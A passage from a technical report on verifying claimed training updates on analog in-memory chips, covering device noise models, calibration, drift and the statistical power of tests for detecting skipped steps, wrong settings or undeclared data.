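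On average there are 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 coincidences, so the mean update is 0.0031. The number of coincidences varies, with a variance of 31 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.79, and so does the size of each step, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. For a device whose mean step is known to be exactly 0.001, the variance of the update is therefore

2.79 × 0.001² + 3.1 × 0.0003² ≈ 0.0000031,

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.00175. That is more than half the mean, so an honest update could easily be 0.001 or 0.005. In about 4% of honest updates, no pulses coincide and the weight doesn't change at all.

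About 91% of this variance comes from the number of coincidences, which depends on the pulse trains. The chip's digital circuits generate those trains, so the trainer can log them. If the logged trains contain three coincidences, the predicted update is 0.0030 and its standard deviation falls to √3 × 0.0003, or about 0.0005, which is less than a third of its value without the log.

The log is fairly compact because the verifier needs only the trains, not the number of coincidences at every device. For a 512 by 512 tile, 1,024 trains of 31 slots take about 4 kilobytes per update, plus the signs. If the pulse generators are pseudorandom, the trainer can instead declare their seed in advance and let the verifier regenerate the trains. This also stops the trainer from choosing trains afterwards to fit a false update.

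Logging helps much less with noisier devices. According to IBM's *Specialized Update Algorithms*, resistive memory responds extremely noisily even to pulses of nominally equal strength. One of IBM's presets for this kind of memory has a mean step of 0.002 and a pulse-to-pulse variation of 375%. With these two values in the example, the update has a mean of 0.0062 and a standard deviation of 0.0136. Knowing that three coincidences occurred reduces the standard deviation only to 0.0130.

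A network can train well on noisy devices, so successful training doesn't show that the devices have low noise. In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, a pulse-to-pulse variation of 150% added only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate.

### When the verifier does not know the device

The calculation so far assumes that the verifier knows the device's mean step. The ratio of this step to the average for the whole tile is the device's *gain*. If the verifier knows only the tile average, the gain is uncertain by 30%, which adds an error of about 0.0009 to the predicted update. For a single update with unknown pulse trains, this error hardly matters because the random part is almost twice as large.

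But the gain stays the same from one update to the next. Over *n* updates in the same direction, the gain error grows as 0.00093 × *n*, while the random part grows only as 0.00175 × √*n*, because random errors partly cancel. After three updates, the gain error is 0.0028 and the random part is 0.0030. The gain error is larger from the fourth update on, when the two are 0.0037 and 0.0035. If the trains are logged, the gain error exceeds the random part from the second coinciding pulse.

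The noise model has to give each device one unknown gain that applies to all its updates, or the verifier has to measure the gain beforehand. With one unknown gain per device, the standard deviation over 100 updates in the same direction is about 0.095. Treating the gain as fresh noise in each update would give about 0.02, and the verifier would then find many honest weights suspicious.

The gain error overtakes the random part later when the devices are more uniform. IBM's preset for a lithium-based electrochemical memory has a device-to-device variation of only 10%. With that figure in the example, the crossover would come at about the 32nd update.

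### Weights that share pulse trains

All the devices on a row share a row train, and all the devices on a column share a column train. If a row carries unusually many pulses, every weight on it will tend to move further than predicted. The updates are therefore correlated even if the devices vary independently.

The strength of the correlation depends on which of the two trains has rarer pulses. Gokmen and colleagues describe how, late in training, many activations are close to 1 and the errors are close to zero. Most slots then carry no pulse for a given error, but when a pulse does occur, it coincides with pulses from many activations and moves many weights at once. Their *update management* rescales the activations and errors so that both kinds of pulse are about equally common, which weakens the correlation without changing the average update.

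Updates to two weights that share a pulse train are still correlated. If both pulse probabilities are 0.316, which gives the example's coincidence probability of 0.1, the correlation is about 0.22 for weights that should move in the same direction. It rises to about 0.91 if the shared train has a pulse probability of 0.1 and the other trains carry a pulse in every slot.

Even a correlation of 0.22 matters when a verifier pools many weights. Averaging the updates of 512 weights that share a train and should all move by the same amount would reduce the noise by a factor of about 23 if the weights were independent. With a correlation of 0.22, it reduces the noise by a factor of only about two, which is what averaging four or five independent weights would achieve.

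Some chip designs would create correlations across the whole tile. Gokmen and Vlasov suggest saving space by using only two random number generators, one for all rows and one for all columns, and report that this did not reduce accuracy. In such a design, rows with equal activations would presumably carry identical pulse trains. Two devices could then receive pulses in the same slots without sharing a row or column.

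Logging the pulse trains removes all of these correlations from the prediction. Once the verifier knows which pulses coincided, the only randomness left in AIHWKit's model is pulse-to-pulse variation, which is independent for each device. Removing the correlations may be as useful to a verifier as reducing the standard deviation.

### What the verifier can read back

To compare the claimed update with a prediction as described so far, the verifier needs the weight to be read before and after the update, and the chip's ordinary reading circuits are far too coarse for this.

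The chip can read weights individually by applying an input of 1 to one row and 0 to the others. Each output is then one weight plus noise. With the tutorial's typical settings, the device contributes noise of 0.01 and the output circuits 0.04. The output converter divides a range of 20 into 254 steps, so one step is about 0.08 in weight units. The mean update in the example is 0.0031, about one twenty-fifth of a step. The weight range from −0.6 to 0.6 covers about 15 steps, although crossing it takes a device about 1,200 pulses.

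The converter is coarse because its range has to cover the sum of hundreds of products. A special reading mode could narrow the range to ±1, which would reduce the converter step to about 0.008. That is still more than twice the size of one update, and the output noise of 0.04 would remain. A useful reading mode would need quieter circuits or longer measurements as well as a finer converter.

### Repeated readings

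A verifier can also read each weight many times and average the readings. Noise of about half a converter step spreads the readings over neighbouring values, so their average comes very close to the true weight. Without noise, a weight between two converter steps would give the same rounded value every time, and averaging would not reduce the rounding error.

But it takes a lot of readings. A single reading has an error of about 0.047, including rounding. To reduce the error in the measured change to 0.0031, the size of the update itself, the verifier would need about 460 readings before the update and 460 after it. Reading a whole 512 by 512 tile takes 512 multiplications, one for each row, for a total of about 470,000. Gokmen and Vlasov's chip design allows 80 nanoseconds for a multiplication and 20 for an update. At those speeds, the readings would take about 38 milliseconds, some 200,000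 times as long as the training step they check.

A faster method is to drive all the rows at once with known patterns of +1 and −1, then solve for the individual weights. Each multiplication gives information about every weight, so the output noise and rounding largely average out over the 512 patterns, but the device noise of 0.01 does not. About 22 sets of patterns before the update and 22 after it would give the same precision as 460 ordinary readings. However, driving every row increases the voltage drop along the wires, and some outputs may exceed the converter's range.

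These estimates assume that the noise is independent from one reading to the next. AIHWKit's short-term noise works this way, so in the simulator a verifier can reach any precision by taking enough readings. Real devices also fluctuate slowly. Le Gallo and colleagues describe low-frequency noise that lasts much longer than it takes to process a batch of data, including *1/f noise*, whose power is inversely proportional to its frequency. A slow fluctuation shifts a whole series of readings together, so averaging the series doesn't remove it. A longer series also includes slower and larger fluctuations. For pure 1/f noise, the typical difference between two successive averages stays the same however long each average lasts.

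Drift causes a similar problem. Le Gallo and colleagues model it as

*g*(*t*) = *g*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) · (*t*/*t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*ν*</sup>,

where *g* is the conductance, *t* is the time since programming, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time of the first reading and *ν* varies from device to device. Suppose that *ν* is 0.05 and that the conductance corresponds to a weight of 0.5 one second after programming. A second later, it has fallen by the equivalent of 0.017, more than five updates. The verifier therefore has to know when each reading took place. AIHWKit's training models apply drift only when the user asks for it, so a simulation with the default settings leaves it out.

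Some of IBM's device models also separate the weight that the pulses change from the weight that the circuits read. Each time a device receives a pulse, the simulator adds a new random offset, called *write noise*, to the readable weight. The offset stays the same until the next pulse, so averaging repeated readings cannot remove it. In the preset for resistive memory with 375% pulse-to-pulse variation, the offset has a standard deviation of about 0.11, equivalent to 56 average steps.

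### Comparing checkpoints many steps apart

Since a single update is hard to see, the verifier could let many accumulate and then compare two checkpoints. Reading a weight once at each checkpoint gives an error of about 0.067, however many updates lie between them. The table continues the worked example for updates that all go in the same direction. Its entries are standard deviations, except for the predicted movement.

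| Updates | Predicted movement | Random part, trains unknown | Random part, trains logged | Unknown gain | Two single readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0018 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 | 0.0037 | 0.067 |
| 25 | 0.078 | 0.0088 | 0.0026 | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.0053 | 0.093 | 0.067 |

The predicted movement exceeds the reading error after about 22 updates. By 100 updates the reading error is fairly unimportant, and the unknown gain contributes the largest error. Spacing the checkpoints further apart therefore makes the verifier depend less on the reading circuits and more on the calibration of each device.

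A weight may reach a hundred updates quickly. AIHWKit applies the pulses for each training example separately, so a batch of ten examples gives every weight ten updates. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many parts of an image, so each weight gets many more. In the first layer of Gokmen and colleagues' network, each weight receives 576 updates per image.

Real updates vary in direction, though. If each direction were random, the typical net movement would grow only with the square root of the number of updates, and it would take about 460 updates to match the reading error. The pulse noise accumulates at the same rate, so more updates would not make the movement easier to distinguish from it.

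To predict the combined change, the verifier also needs the activations and errors at every update in between, which a log of the converter readings supplies. The activations and errors depend on weights that nobody has read, so without the log the verifier would have to simulate the whole stretch of training, and the simulated weights would gradually diverge from those on the chip.

In the soft-bounds model, if two otherwise identical devices start with slightly different weights, each pulse they both receive brings the weights a little closer together. With a step of 0.001 and bounds of ±0.6, the difference shrinks to 37% of its initial size after 600 pulses, or about 190 updates of the size in the example. This makes early noise less of a problem, but it also means that if a trainer falsified one update and ran the next several hundred honestly, the later checkpoint would contain little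 trace of the false one.

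## How noise models are fitted and how well they match real chips

The examples so far assumed values for the noise model's parameters, such as a mean step of 0.001 with 30% variation. For a real chip, an engineer has to find these values by calibration, which means applying pulses to some real devices, reading their conductances and adjusting the parameters until the simulated devices behave like the measured ones.

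Calibration can describe an average device, a population of devices, or one particular chip. For an average device, it gives a single response curve, which shows how much each pulse changes a typical device. For a population, it also gives the spread around that curve. An engineer can then simulate a realistic chip, but still doesn't know which devices on a real chip respond strongly or weakly. Calibrating a particular chip gives every device its own values. The soft-bounds model has at least four per device (an upward step, a downward step and two bounds), so a 512 by 512 tile needs more than a million values, which become less accurate as the chip changes.

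The published models mostly describe an average device or a population of devices. A population model is enough for a designer who wants to know whether networks will train on a new kind of memory, but a verifier would much rather have a model of the particular chip, because the fixed differences between devices soon outweigh the random variation.

### Phase-change memory

AIHWKit's noise model for phase-change memory describes a population of devices. Le Gallo and colleagues say its developers fitted it to a large number of device measurements. The measured data in their tutorial come from an earlier study, which they also cite for IBM's Fusion chip, an array of 512 by 2,048 phase-change devices (about 1.05 million).

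The model starts with a target conductance for each device. It draws the actual conductance from a normal distribution centred on that target, with a standard deviation that depends on the target. It then applies drift using the power law from the previous section, with an exponent that depends on the conductance and varies from device to device. Finally, it adds slow read noise from a normal distribution whose standard deviation depends on the time since programming. The simulator draws this noise once for each moment at which the user tests the network.

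Le Gallo and colleagues plot measured and simulated conductances over time, but they give no number for how closely the two agree. They note that the simulation assumes all the devices reached their targets at the same moment, while in the experiment some took more attempts than others.

This matters only shortly after programming, when a one-second timing error can change a weight by as much as several training updates, as in the earlier drift example. An hour later, the same error changes the weight by only about 0.000005.

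A published formula gives the size of the programming error on another phase-change chip. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, reproduce a formula that Le Gallo and others fitted in 2023 to data from a chip with 64 cores:

*σ* = *c*<sub>0</sub>*W*<sub>max</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>|*W*| + *c*<sub>2</sub>|*W*|²/*W*<sub>max</sub> + *c*<sub>3</sub>|*W*|³/*W*<sub>max</sub>².

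Here *W* is the target weight, *W*<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight in the column, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the error. The coefficients *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>3</sub> are 0.012, 0.245, −0.54 and 0.40 for weights above 0.292 *W*<sub>max</sub>, and 0.014, 0.224, −0.72 and 0.952 for weights below it.

If the largest weight is 1, the formula gives an error of 0.014 for a weight of zero, 0.050 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.117 for a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.292, the error jumps by about 14%, from 0.042 to 0.047, probably because the researchers fitted the two ranges separately. The jump would hardly affect a prediction of network accuracy, but a verifier would hold two almost identical weights to noticeably different standards.

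Both of these models describe weights programmed for inference, not training updates. For inference, a controller can pulse a device, read it and correct it until it is close enough to the target, so the remaining error depends partly on when the controller stops. In-memory stochastic gradient descent applies its pulses without checking the result.

A verifier who copies a checkpoint onto a second chip could still use the inference models to estimate how accurate the copy is. For a weight of 0.5, the copying error would be roughly ten times the mean update in the worked example when both are on the same scale.

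For training, AIHWKit simulates phase-change memory with a separate model that represents each weight by a pair of devices. Update pulses change each device's conductance in only one direction, and the model occasionally resets the devices. Fitting this model requires measurements of individual pulses.

### Training presets for resistive memory

AIHWKit's training presets are ready-made sets of parameters. According to Le Gallo and colleagues, the developers set them from measurements, and there are presets for resistive memory, electrochemical memory, capacitors and phase-change memory. One of the resistive presets assumes that the step size changes exponentially with the weight. Two others use a version of the soft-bounds model and come from the same study of resistive arrays, one made with hafnium oxide and the other with a material the researchers had optimised. A verifier therefore can't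 choose a preset just by knowing that a chip uses resistive memory, because the parameters depend on how the manufacturer made the devices, and even the shape of the response curve can differ.

Users can also fit a model to their own devices. In the tutorial's example, Le Gallo and colleagues applied 200 upward pulses and then 200 downward pulses to a resistive device to find the limits of its conductance. They then alternated single upward and downward pulses 100 times. Each pair raises the conductance slightly if the upward step is larger and lowers it if the downward step is larger, so the device settles at its *symmetry point*, where the two steps are equal. AIHWKit's fitting tool used the resulting curve to estimate most of the model's parameters, including the mean step size and the conductance bounds.

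The tool could not estimate device-to-device variation from the example's single device, so Le Gallo and colleagues assumed 10%. That is reasonable for demonstrating the software, but the guess would matter a lot to a verifier, because it determines how soon a device's unknown gain outweighs the random part of its updates.

Measuring a small number of devices would be enough to replace this guess. When the values follow a normal distribution, the relative error in a standard deviation estimated from *n* devices is about 1/√(2*n*). Fifty devices would give the device-to-device variation to within about 10%, and 5,000 would give it to within about 1%.

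The larger problem is that device-to-device variation may not follow a normal distribution. If gains were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, about 0.04% of devices would have a negative gain, or about 114 in a 512 by 512 tile. Real arrays, such as the one Renaudineau and colleagues measured, can have many more devices that barely respond or move the wrong way.

Manufacturing faults can also leave devices permanently stuck. *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a simulator of analog and digital in-memory chips, treats rates of up to 1.75% stuck at high conductance and 9% stuck at low conductance as realistic for resistive memory. At both limits, a 512 by 512 tile would have about 28,000 stuck devices. If a verifier fitted a normal distribution to the working devices, an honest trainer's stuck devices would look like thousands of impossible updates.

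### What other models include and leave out

The device model in NeuroSim V1.5 is simpler than AIHWKit's pulse-by-pulse model. For each conductance level, the user supplies a mean and a standard deviation, and the simulator draws each device's conductance from a normal distribution. It can also add stuck devices and drift. It covers only inference, so it gives a verifier a distribution for stored weights but not for the conductance change a pulse causes.

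NeuroSim V1.5 can also simulate noise without modeling individual devices. For each correct result, the user supplies the mean and standard deviation of the tile's output, taken from detailed circuit simulations or measurements of a real chip. This captures the combined effect of devices and circuits, but it doesn't show which device caused an error. Read and colleagues advise against combining this mode with the device-level one, because that would count some of the noise twice. A verifier would make the same mistake by adding a separate term for device noise to a measured output error.

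*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) models the circuits in more detail. The voltage drop along a column depends on which inputs are active, so it changes during the multiplication. The model divides the 512 devices in a column into groups of 64, replaces each group with a simple equivalent circuit and recalculates the current every nanosecond. It also includes small errors from the transistors beside each device and from the amplifier at the end of the column.

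The read noise in one model was fitted to measurements of 16,384 phase-change devices, each read 4,096 times at intervals of 2.89 microseconds, for a record of about 12 milliseconds per device. The measured noise was mostly 1/f noise. The fitted spectrum was then extended to the nanosecond timescale of a multiplication, which is much shorter than the interval between readings.

The model leaves out random telegraph noise, in which a device's conductance jumps suddenly between levels. Luquin and colleagues saw such jumps in some of their devices but judged that they matter only over times much longer than a multiplication takes. Leaving them out is sensible for inference, but a verifier might compare checkpoints minutes or hours apart, and a device that jumped in between would look as though it had received pulses.

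### How large the disagreement is

Luquin and colleagues report that the circuit part of their model closely matches a detailed circuit simulator. Their model gave an error of 2.51% and the simulator gave 2.54%, where error is the standard deviation of the difference between the actual and correct outputs, divided by the standard deviation of the correct output.

The comparison also covered the 102,400 separate products that made up 200 column sums, because two models can have the same overall error and still differ in individual outputs. Including the voltage drop along the wires improved this match the most. Both models are simulations, so the comparison shows only that the fast one is a good substitute for the slow one, which may itself differ from a finished chip.

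The read noise, by contrast, came from real devices. Simulated and measured spectra had the same slope, and the noise at 50 kilohertz depended on conductance in nearly the same way, except in low-conductance devices, where noise from the measuring equipment raised the measured values. A verifier who used those values without correcting them would overestimate the noise at the lowest conductances and so make a test more lenient.

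*Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* provides the comparison closest to a training update. Its model calculates a device's conductance from the movement of ions and electrons through a thin molecular film. The paper compares the model with measurements over 16,520 pulses that raised the conductance step by step and another 16,520 that lowered it again. The typical error was 36.2 microsiemens, or 0.84%. With stronger pulses, which pushed the device into saturation, the error was 150.2 microsiemens, or 2.90%.

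An error of 0.84% is excellent for predicting the conductance, but it is large compared with the effect of a single pulse. If the percentage refers to the full conductance range, the error is equivalent to about 139 pulses. It is also more than 1,000 times the pulse-to-pulse variation the same paper reports.

A verifier needs to know the error in the predicted weight changes, which can't be determined from the error in conductance alone. If the simulated curve were 0.84% too high throughout, every predicted step would still be correct. If that error built up steadily over 4,000 pulses, each predicted step would be off by about 3.5%, and if it built up over 400 pulses, by about 35%. A better comparison would start real and simulated devices at the same conductance, apply the same few pulses many times, and compare the full distributions of the resulting changes.

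### A chip that changes after calibration

Even a perfect calibration describes a chip only at the time of the measurements. Luquin and colleagues reduced this problem by programming their devices days before measuring them and finishing the measurements within two hours. With a drift exponent of 0.05, a device programmed three days earlier loses only about 0.14% of its conductance in two hours, while a device that received a pulse one second earlier loses about 36% in the same time. Their procedure was a good way to isolate read noise, but devices in training have usually received a pulse recently.

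AIHWKit can compensate for drift in simulations of inference. It records the average output for a fixed set of inputs just after programming, repeats the measurement later and scales all the outputs by the ratio of the two averages. This removes the average drift but not the differences between devices. If most devices in a tile have a drift exponent of 0.05 and one has an exponent of 0.06, a weight of 0.5 stored in that one would appear as about 0.446 after a day, even with compensation. This error is about 17 times the mean update in the worked example.

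During training, a single factor would work even less well. Drift in phase-change memory restarts with every pulse, so the devices would be at different points on their drift curves, and a verifier would need each device's drift exponent and the time of its last pulse.

Temperature can change a device's response. The molecular memristor model uses a temperature of 25°C and an energy barrier of 130 millielectronvolts, which ions have to cross as the device switches. Ions would cross about 18% more often at 35°C, according to the standard formula for thermally activated processes. The size of a weight step need not change by the same amount, but a calibration should still record the temperature.

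Keeping temperature separate from random variation would also help. Read and colleagues' output statistics can come from circuit simulations that vary device properties, temperature and voltage together, which is convenient for estimating the overall error. But a chip has roughly one temperature during a training step, so warming would probably shift many devices in the same direction. A noise model that included this shift in each device's independent noise would miss the correlation.

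Repeated writing may also wear devices out. Le Gallo and colleagues call high endurance critical for in-memory stochastic gradient descent because the devices receive so many pulses. Their fitting example used 600 pulses, but the same tutorial simulates training for 100 passes through 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which gives each weight 6 million opportunities to change. If only one in ten produced a pulse, a device would receive 600,000 pulses, 1,000 times as many as in the fitting example.

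The molecular memristor paper cites an endurance of 10<sup>12</sup> write cycles, but a device can still work after that many cycles while responding differently than it did when new. AIHWKit keeps each device's mean step fixed, so it can't show how quickly wear would make a calibration inaccurate.

A device's position may also matter. Read and colleagues sample each device independently of its neighbours, although they note that a user could supply measured values for a particular area. If one side of a chip had a slightly thicker memory film, for example, all the devices there might respond more weakly than the model predicts.

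The voltage drop along the wires depends on position too. AIHWKit simulates this drop separately for each column, which assumes that iterative programming has already corrected most of the differences between columns. Weights don't get this correction when training pulses change them without checking the result.

### Network accuracy as evidence for a noise model

Developers built these simulators mainly to predict how accurately a neural network would run or train on an analog chip. A simulator can predict this correctly even if it gets the distribution of individual updates wrong. Each tile output sums errors from hundreds of devices, and such a sum is approximately normal for many different distributions of the individual errors. During training, later gradients also correct some errors by pushing back weights that moved too far.

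Accuracy may be a weak test of a noise model, as an experiment in the AIHWKit tutorial shows. Le Gallo and colleagues took a preset based on resistive arrays, multiplied its write noise and its various standard deviations by a common factor, and simulated training on handwritten digits with a later version of Tiki-Taka. With variation up to about 120% of the measured level, the network kept at least 99% of the accuracy it reached with none. A noise model with none of the measured variation and one with 20% too much would therefore predict almost the same accuracy, but they would lead a verifier to very different conclusions about a claimed update.

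Luquin and colleagues found something similar for inference. They trained two language models with simple normal noise and then tested them with their more realistic noise model. The networks tolerated the realistic random read noise well, even though its distribution differed from that of the training noise. The voltage drop, a systematic error, caused much larger losses until the researchers corrected the average output of each column.

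Accuracy is a better check when the network tolerates little noise. Read and colleagues simulated four chip designs with different output errors, including a resistive chip whose errors they took from measurements. Small image classifiers performed about equally well on all four, losing only about 2% accuracy on the resistive chip, whose errors had the widest spread. ResNet-50, a larger classifier, kept high accuracy on only two of the designs, and an image transformer did so on only one. A verifier can therefore use a sensitive network to detect a noise model that greatly underestimates the noise. But many different errors could cause the same drop in accuracy, so the verifier would not know from the drop alone what to correct.

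The limitation comes mostly from how people use the measurements. An engineer who has raw readings from each device, along with the pulses and times, could use the same data to fit a model that predicts updates. If none of AIHWKit's standard formulas fits, a user can enter a measured response curve as a series of points, and the simulator will interpolate between them. For inference, a user can write a new noise model.

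To measure pulse-to-pulse variation, an engineer would have to return a device to the same conductance and repeat the same pulses many times, because a simple response curve shows only one random outcome for each pulse. The spread of the results would also include read noise, which the engineer could estimate by reading the device repeatedly without pulsing it, and then subtract. To check the fit, the engineer would also need to set aside some measurements and see whether the model predicted them.

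Under ideal conditions, an engineer could quickly measure the gain of every device on a particular tile. Suppose that the devices follow the worked example and each receives 200 upward pulses. The mean weight change is 0.2, with an uncertainty of about 2% from pulse-to-pulse variation. Averaging 50 readings before the pulses and 50 after them leaves a reading error of about 5%. The engineer would then know each gain to within about 5% instead of 30%. At Gokmen and Vlasov's speed of 80 nanoseconds per multiplication, the readings for all 262,144 devices would take about 4 milliseconds.

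Slow read noise and write noise would make this harder on a real chip, because averaging doesn't remove them. The gain may also vary with the weight, so the engineer would have to repeat the procedure at several starting values. Even so, the calculation suggests that measuring every device could be practical. The 200 pulses would change the weights, though, so anyone recalibrating during a training run would have to restore them afterwards, which would introduce programming error.

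## The statistical test and its power when the noise model is right

If the noise model describes the chip perfectly, the verifier can set the false alarm rate exactly and calculate how large a departure must be for the test to detect it. The numbers below are illustrative calculations for a 512 by 512 tile with 262,144 weights. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that honest residuals are independent and normally distributed. In AIHWKit this is roughly true if the trainer logs the pulse trains, because the log removes the correlations between weights.

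### Building the test

The trainer first commits to the claimed update, along with the starting weights, data and settings. The verifier then does the following:

1. Choose a *statistic*, a single number calculated from an update, which should be larger for more suspicious updates.
2. Simulate the declared step *N* times, with fresh random noise each time.
3. Calculate the statistic for every simulated update and for the claimed one.
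4. Count the simulated updates that score at least as high as the claimed one. If there are *b* of them, the *Monte Carlo p-value* is

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*N* + 1).

The verifier rejects the claim if *p* is no larger than the chosen false alarm rate. For example, if 2 of 99 simulated updates score at least as high as the claimed one, *p* is 3/100, so the verifier rejects the claim at a false alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%.

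This works because an honest update is one more draw from the distribution that the simulator samples. The claimed update and the 99 simulated ones are then 100 draws from the same distribution, so the claimed one is equally likely to have any rank among them and has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. This holds for any noise distribution and any statistic, even if the distribution has no known formula. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) requires the simulated results to be independent draws from the null distribution for this p-value to be valid.

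*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using *b*/*N*, the simple share of simulated updates that score at least as high, causes too many false alarms. With 20 simulations and a 5% threshold, honest steps would fail 9.5% of the time. The share can also be exactly zero, which is a bigger problem when there are many tests. If a verifier ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 honest steps, about ten steps would get a value of zero and fail at any threshold.

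The simulated cut-off varies from run to run. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that it isn't the true cut-off, but the test is still exact because the false alarm rate averages over both the honest updates and the simulations. The verdict on a single update can still depend on which simulations were drawn. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) distinguishes this average kind of validity from validity for fixed data. Suppose 6% of all possible honest updates would score at least as high as the claimed one. The claimed update should pass a test at the 5% level, but with 999 simulations it would fail about 8% of the time. Two verifiers could therefore disagree about a borderline case, so the parties should agree on how to choose the simulator's random seed.

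Nineteen simulations are enough for a 5% test, but using so few loses some power. A departure that the test would detect 95% of the time with unlimited simulations is detected about 90% of the time with 19. Using 38 simulations can give less power than using 19. The test still rejects only if the claimed update scores higher than every simulation, because even one higher simulated score would give a *p* of 2/39, just above 5%. The actual false alarm rate therefore falls to 2.6%, which lowers power. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) studies the same kind of effect in permutation tests, which shuffle the data instead of simulating it. The verifier can avoid the problem by making *N* + 1 a multiple of 20.

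### Choosing a statistic

All the statistics have the same false alarm rate, but they differ in power. Most of the useful ones start from the residuals, which the verifier computes using each weight's predicted mean and standard deviation. These predictions can come from formulas or from a separate set of simulations. If they are slightly wrong, the test loses some power but stays valid, because the verifier uses the same predictions for the simulated updates and the claimed one.

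The *sum of squared residuals* measures the total discrepancy. For an honest tile it averages 262,144, with a standard deviation of about 724. It is a sensible default because, among all tests, it has the best worst-case power against shifts of a given total size (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011, *Global testing under sparse alternatives*). The verifier should also reject a sum that is far too small, to catch the idle trainer from the earlier example.

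The *largest residual* test is meant to detect a single weight that is badly wrong. In an honest tile, the largest residual exceeds 5.2 standard deviations 5% of the time. Noise differs between devices, so a change in a weight that is easy to detect on one device can be undetectable on a noisier one. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (2022) analyses this test when noise levels differ.

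The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the claimed update is under the declared step and under one named alternative, such as a skipped step. No test is more powerful when both hypotheses are fully specified. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, restated in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of how physicists search for unexpected signals. If the alternative shifts the residuals by known amounts, the likelihood ratio reduces to a *projection*, a sum of the residuals with each weighted in proportion to its expected shift.

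Amram and colleagues explain that when nobody can calculate the likelihood of a simulator's noise, the verifier can train a classifier to distinguish simulated honest updates from simulated dishonest ones, and the classifier's score will approximate the likelihood ratio. A poor classifier would miss more cheating, but it wouldn't raise the false alarm rate as long as the verifier ranks its scores against fresh simulations.

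Instead of reading every weight, the verifier can apply a *probe input* to the tile before and after the step and compare the change in the outputs with the prediction. Karvonen and colleagues similarly use random projections to compress a language model's internal activations into short fingerprints. One random probe takes one multiplication before the step and one after, while reading the tile row by row takes 512 each time. But each output mixes all the weights in a column, so a departure has to be about five times as large to be detectable, even without reading noise. The probes must also stay secret until the trainer has committed to the update, or the trainer could choose false changes that cancel in every output.

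A probe that matches the declared data is much more sensitive. For a single training example, the verifier can drive each row with +1 or −1 to match the sign of that row's activation, so that the expected changes in a column add up. If every weight should move by 0.0031, as in the earlier worked example, each output should change by about 1.6, while the noise from the two readings is only about 0.33.

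### How large a departure must be

The *total shift* of a departure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts it causes in the residuals. If a departure moves every weight in the tile by 0.1 standard deviations, the total shift is 0.1 × 512, or about 51.

A total shift of Δ raises the average sum of squares by Δ². For a false alarm rate of 5%, the verifier sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average. For 95% power, the shift must raise the average 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold. Δ² must therefore be about 2 × 1.645 × 724, or roughly 2,400, which makes Δ about 49. If the shift is spread evenly, that is 0.096 noise standard deviations per weight.

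A projection onto the right direction has a standard deviation of 1 in honest steps, and the departure shifts it by the full Δ. A test based on this projection therefore needs a total shift of only 2 × 1.645 ≈ 3.3, or 0.0064 per weight.

The sum of squares does so much worse because it includes the noise from all 262,144 independent directions in which the departure could lie, while the projection includes the noise from only one. Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit (2017) show in *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in R^d* that when the direction is unknown, the smallest shift any test can reliably detect grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, which is about 23 for this tile. This limit doesn't grow when the problem has essentially one dimension. A better general-purpose statistic could reduce the figure of 49 somewhat, but it couldn't get close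 to 3.3 in every case.

Larger networks are still easier to check if the departure affects every weight. For the 123.5 million analog weights in the language model that Wu and colleagues simulated, the sum of squares needs a total shift of about 227, which is only 0.02 per weight.

The largest residual can detect a change of about 6.8 standard deviations in a single weight, whereas the sum of squares can detect such a change only when it reaches 49 standard deviations. But if every weight shifts by the same amount, the largest residual can detect the shift only when it is nearly one standard deviation per weight, about ten times the smallest shift that the sum of squares can detect.

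Some departures affect more than one weight but not all of them. The results of Arias-Castro and colleagues apply to very large numbers of weights, but as a rough guide for this tile, they suggest using the sum of squares when a departure shifts more than about 512 weights and the largest residual when it shifts fewer than about 23. For numbers in between, Donoho and Jin (2004) recommend, in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, counting how many residuals exceed a given level and comparing the count with the number expected by chance.

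For example, suppose that a departure shifts 150 weights by 3 standard deviations each. The sum of squares detects it about 59% of the time and the largest residual about 88%. The departure raises the number of residuals larger than 4 on a tile from about 17 to about 40, so counting them would detect it more than 99% of the time. The *higher criticism* statistic tries many thresholds and uses the most surprising count, so the verifier doesn't have to guess the best threshold beforehand. It would suit the training method that changes fewer than one weight in a thousand at each step, because using the wrong data would then affect at most a few hundred weights.

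### Skipped steps, wrong settings and other data

Suppose now each weight should move by a tenth of its noise standard deviation, so the predicted update has a total length of about 51 standard deviations. The table gives the power of three statistics at a false alarm rate of 5%. The projection uses the predicted update as its direction and rejects values that are too high or too low. "Unrelated" means the two gradients are at right angles. The noise is the same size in every row.

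| What the trainer did | Sum of squares | Largest residual | Projection on predicted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the step and submitted artificial noise | 97% | 6% | over 99% |
| Used a learning rate 10% too high | 5% | 5% | over 99% |
| Used other data with an unrelated gradient | over 99% | 6% | over 99% |
| Used other data with a very similar gradient (correlation 0.9) | 18% | 5% | over 99% |
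| Added undeclared data with an unrelated gradient half as long | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| Changed one weight by 7 standard deviations | 6% | 97% | 5% |

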